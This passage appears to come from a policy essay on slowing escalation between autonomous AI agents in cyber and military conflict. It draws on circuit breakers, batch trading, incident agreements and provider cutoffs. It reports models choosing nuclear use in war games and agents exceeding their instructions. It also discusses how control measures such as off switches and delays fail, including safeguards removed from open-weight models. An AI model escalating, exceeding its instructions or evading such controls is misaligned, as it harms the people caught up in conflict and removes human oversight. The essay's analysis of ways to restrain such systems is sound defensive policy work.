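Separate halts can also interact. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of shares that hit their upper price limits during a market collapse. On one measure, the limits' pull on prices grew six-fold once the market was within 3 per cent of a market-wide halt.

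Armies have behaved in a similar way before ceasefires. In August 2006 Israel expanded its ground offensive in Lebanon just before a ceasefire whose terms the UN Security Council had already approved. A long halt would also threaten an agent's access to a rival's network, because the rival could use the time to find the agent and close the way in. The agent's holder would then have a reason to use that access before the halt began. An hour is enough for a telephone call and a first look at the logs, but usually not for a thorough search of a large network, so short halts should create less pressure to act early.

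The choice of trigger also matters. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* presents a model in which a halt triggered by price volatility, rather than by the size of the fall, weakens the magnet effect. For agents, a comparable trigger would be the number of attacks that no person has yet reviewed. This number measures the loss of control directly, and the holder can act on it before much damage has occurred.

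### Trading in batches

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes a way to remove most of the reward for speed. Exchanges now process orders one at a time, as they arrive. They would instead collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then fill them together at a single price.

The race they want to end is expensive. A cable completed in 2010, at an estimated cost of $300 million, cut the round-trip time for messages between New York and Chicago from 16 milliseconds to 13, and microwave links soon made it obsolete. The typical mismatch between the price of the E-mini and that of a fund tracking the same index lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011. The profit from exploiting each mismatch hardly changed, so traders kept paying for speed.

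If a market batches orders every tenth of a second, a trader who is 3 thousandths of a second faster has an advantage only when news arrives in the last 3 thousandths of a second before a batch closes, or 3 per cent of the time. With one batch a second, the figure is 0.3 per cent.

The military counterpart would be a rule that agents may launch counterattacks only on the hour. At that pace, the 693 moves that push Schelling's example past the limit for peace would take 29 days instead of 12 minutes, and people could review each one.

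The comparison with a financial exchange has two weak points. An exchange holds back everyone's orders, but a rival that secretly kept attacking at full speed would go nearly an hour without facing a reply. A holder whose agents have been destroyed also can't act in the next batch, as a trader who lost the last one could. Batching would not prevent deliberate escalation either. In Payne's war games, both sides' moves took effect at the same time, and the models still used nuclear weapons.

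### Which actions should wait

Most proposals for slowing military AI are general calls for delay. *The Politics of Speed*, a United Nations University essay, calls for "deliberate friction", including limits on how fast a model may retrain without human oversight. It notes that an owner can audit software more easily in a data centre than on a drone, but that even a three-second delay could be critical against a fast attack. Nobody can correct the software in a missile with built-in AI once it is in flight, so approval has to come before launch.

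In Foreign Policy In Focus, the security researcher Saima Afzal proposes that India and Pakistan adopt "decision buffers" for crises and require human approval for all high-risk targeting. Afzal also wants the two countries to communicate in real time during crises, because a late explanation looks the same as silence.

Delays do the least harm when they apply only to serious, rare actions. An agent could isolate its own infected machines at once, wait ten minutes before disabling a foreign server, and need two people's consent before releasing anything that spreads by itself, since nobody can recall such a program. Even isolation can do harm. In the invented case of the power company and the port, the shipping firm cut its links, which stopped the cranes and alarmed the navy.

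Delays limit cascades by reducing the number of replies. If the average harm grows by a factor of 1.2 each round, and reviewers on both sides use the delay to cancel half the replies, the factor falls to 0.6. Total harm then averages 2.5 times that of the first attack, instead of growing without limit.

### Agreements between states

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, after years of their warships harassing and sometimes hitting one another. It barred crews from simulating attacks on each other's ships, and the two navies met regularly to review incidents. It did not limit the size of either fleet. Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, judges that the agreement only mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict.

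Horowitz suggests a similar agreement on autonomous incidents, which could build on existing talks between the United States and China about encounters at sea. Governments would tell each other about the autonomous systems they deploy and about accidents involving them. This addresses one of the hardest steps in stopping accidental escalation, which is convincing the other side that nobody ordered the attack. A government that had reported harmless malfunctions in peacetime would be easier to believe when it said an attack was also a malfunction.

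But nobody can see how autonomous a drone's software is in the way that a captain can see where another ship's guns are pointing. Horowitz therefore expects the agreement to work best in peacetime, and he notes that openness could help a rival improve its own systems. The easiest measures would be ones that make a system safer but not more capable, like the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, although it is unclear what the AI equivalent would be.

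The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in 2023, and it has sixty endorsers. One of its provisions is that endorsers should be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. An off switch is useful against accidents, but only if someone notices the problem in time, and the declaration is not binding.

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Britain and France have made similar commitments. The states that have made these commitments are mostly those with the least reason to automate, and Horowitz doubts that a government afraid of losing its leaders in a first strike would join them. The commitments also don't cover the warnings and advice that inform a launch decision, so an officer could honor them and still launch because of a false alarm from an AI system.

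On 21 November 2026, the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons again failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was sufficient. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states in favour of a treaty in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but JURIST reports that this count includes states that are only open to negotiating one.

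A group of government experts will draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and members will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss chair of the conference called this a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate. The convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block agreement. If each of the 128 members independently had a 1 per cent chance of objecting, the chance of at least one objection would be 72 per cent.

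States that want a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons could negotiate one outside the UN, as they did with landmines in 1997. The treaty might restrain its members, but it would do little in a crisis between powers that hadn't joined. It also might not cover an agent that shuts down a port's computers, so it could leave out the cyber conflicts in which people have the least time to intervene.

### Limits on private agents

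Companies that run agents depend on other firms that can interrupt those agents. A cloud provider can cap an account's connections or shut the account down within seconds. Network operators can slow suspicious traffic, and a payment company can stop a runaway agent from renting more machines. These firms are the closest equivalent to an exchange that can halt trading, because the agents' actions pass through their systems.

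Payment and cloud companies have limited power to stop a customer by cutting off service. In December 2010, without a court order, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, which was publishing secret American diplomatic cables. WikiLeaks said it lost 95 per cent of its revenue, but it stayed online and later accepted bitcoin. Three American firms supply more than half of the world's cloud computing. A government that could tell them whose agents to switch off would hold much of the concentrated power that wide ownership of AI is meant to prevent. Clear rules on when a provider may cut off a customer, and a right of appeal afterwards, would reduce that danger without slowing an emergency shutdown.

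People can sometimes stop an attack without any such authority. In May 2017 a program called WannaCry was spreading around the world through the same Windows flaw that NotPetya used six weeks later. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, saw that it tried to contact an unregistered web address, and bought the address for about $11 to study the program. WannaCry turned out to shut itself down whenever the address answered. NotPetya had no such shutdown switch. Holders could build one into their agents, but they would have to keep enemies from using it to turn off their defences.

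Identifying agents would help mainly with accidents. If each agent carried a digital credential that named its holder, the victim of a malfunction could contact the right company in minutes instead of guessing who was responsible and retaliating. An honest holder's agent would still carry its credential when it exceeded its instructions. A deliberate attacker would leave the credential off or steal someone else's, so victims should use a valid credential to decide whom to contact but not treat it as grounds for retaliation. Networks could encourage adoption by giving unidentified agents slower service and fewer permissions.

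None of these controls can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Anyone with a copy can run it without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Such models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restricting a closed model may delay a determined attacker only by months.

Hardware adds some delay. A model the size of Kimi-K3 needs at least 18 specialised chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and most private holders would have to rent them from a provider that can set conditions. Providers lose some of this control as smaller models catch up, but the benefit is that no government or company can switch off everyone's agents at once. Limits at the receiving end, such as a port that rejects commands from unknown senders, work against both large and small models and need no central authority.

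### Staying fast in secret

Even a holder that wants everyone to slow down has a reason to stay fast. If the first ten minutes decide a contest, a side that ignores an agreed ten-minute delay will beat a rival that observes it. The delay may be a single software setting that its owner can change in moments, and in peacetime rivals cannot tell whether a side intends to keep the agreement. Schelling's padlock reasoning implies that giving up surprise reassures a rival only if the rival can see that it has been given up.

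A government acting in good faith could also break an agreed pause because of a rumour, much as Chainguard released the PHP fix early because it believed that attacks had begun.

Tamper-proof records, which the UNU essay also recommends, could show afterwards whether a side had waited. This should deter a government from acting early if it expects to need its rival's trust again, but not if it expects to win outright.

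Some restraints benefit the side that adopts them even if its rival does not, which is the best reply to the problem of cheating. Suppose that in the exchange where each reply does 1.2 times the harm of the one before, only one side has reviewers who cancel half its replies. Its factor falls to 0.6 while its rival's stays at 1.2, so each pair of replies multiplies the harm by 0.72 and the exchange dies out on average. If the rival attacked first, the restrained side suffers about 3.6 times the harm of that attack and inflicts about 2.1 times. It suffers more than its rival, but far less than it would in an exchange that keeps growing.

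The benefit disappears if the rival takes advantage of restraint by raising its own factor above about 1.67. Restraint is also a poor choice for a side that one unanswered attack could disable. Backups and spare systems therefore make it easier to wait, and like restraint, they work without anyone's agreement.

The table matches the main measures to the dangers they address.

| Measure | Who can operate it | What it mainly reduces | Main weakness |
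| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short halt or cap on attacks | Each holder; governments for companies at home | Cascades | Rivals may rush to act before a halt |
| Counterattacks at fixed times | Each holder | Cascades and the reward for speed | No help to a side already disabled |
| Human approval of grave actions | Each holder | Accidental escalation and cascades | Reviewers may rely on the same wrong data |
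| Incident agreements | Pairs of states | Misreading of accidents | Rivals cannot see how autonomous a system is |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Nuclear powers | Accidental nuclear war | Leaves out warnings and advice |
| Provider limits and credentials | Cloud, network and payment firms | Private accidents and runaway agents | Open-weight models and stolen credentials |
| Backups and forces that survive attack | Each holder | Fear of a first strike | Cost |

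Pauses and agreements do little to reduce use-it-or-lose-it pressure, and a long halt that everyone expects would increase it. Quick recovery combined with reliable attribution remains the more promising remedy.
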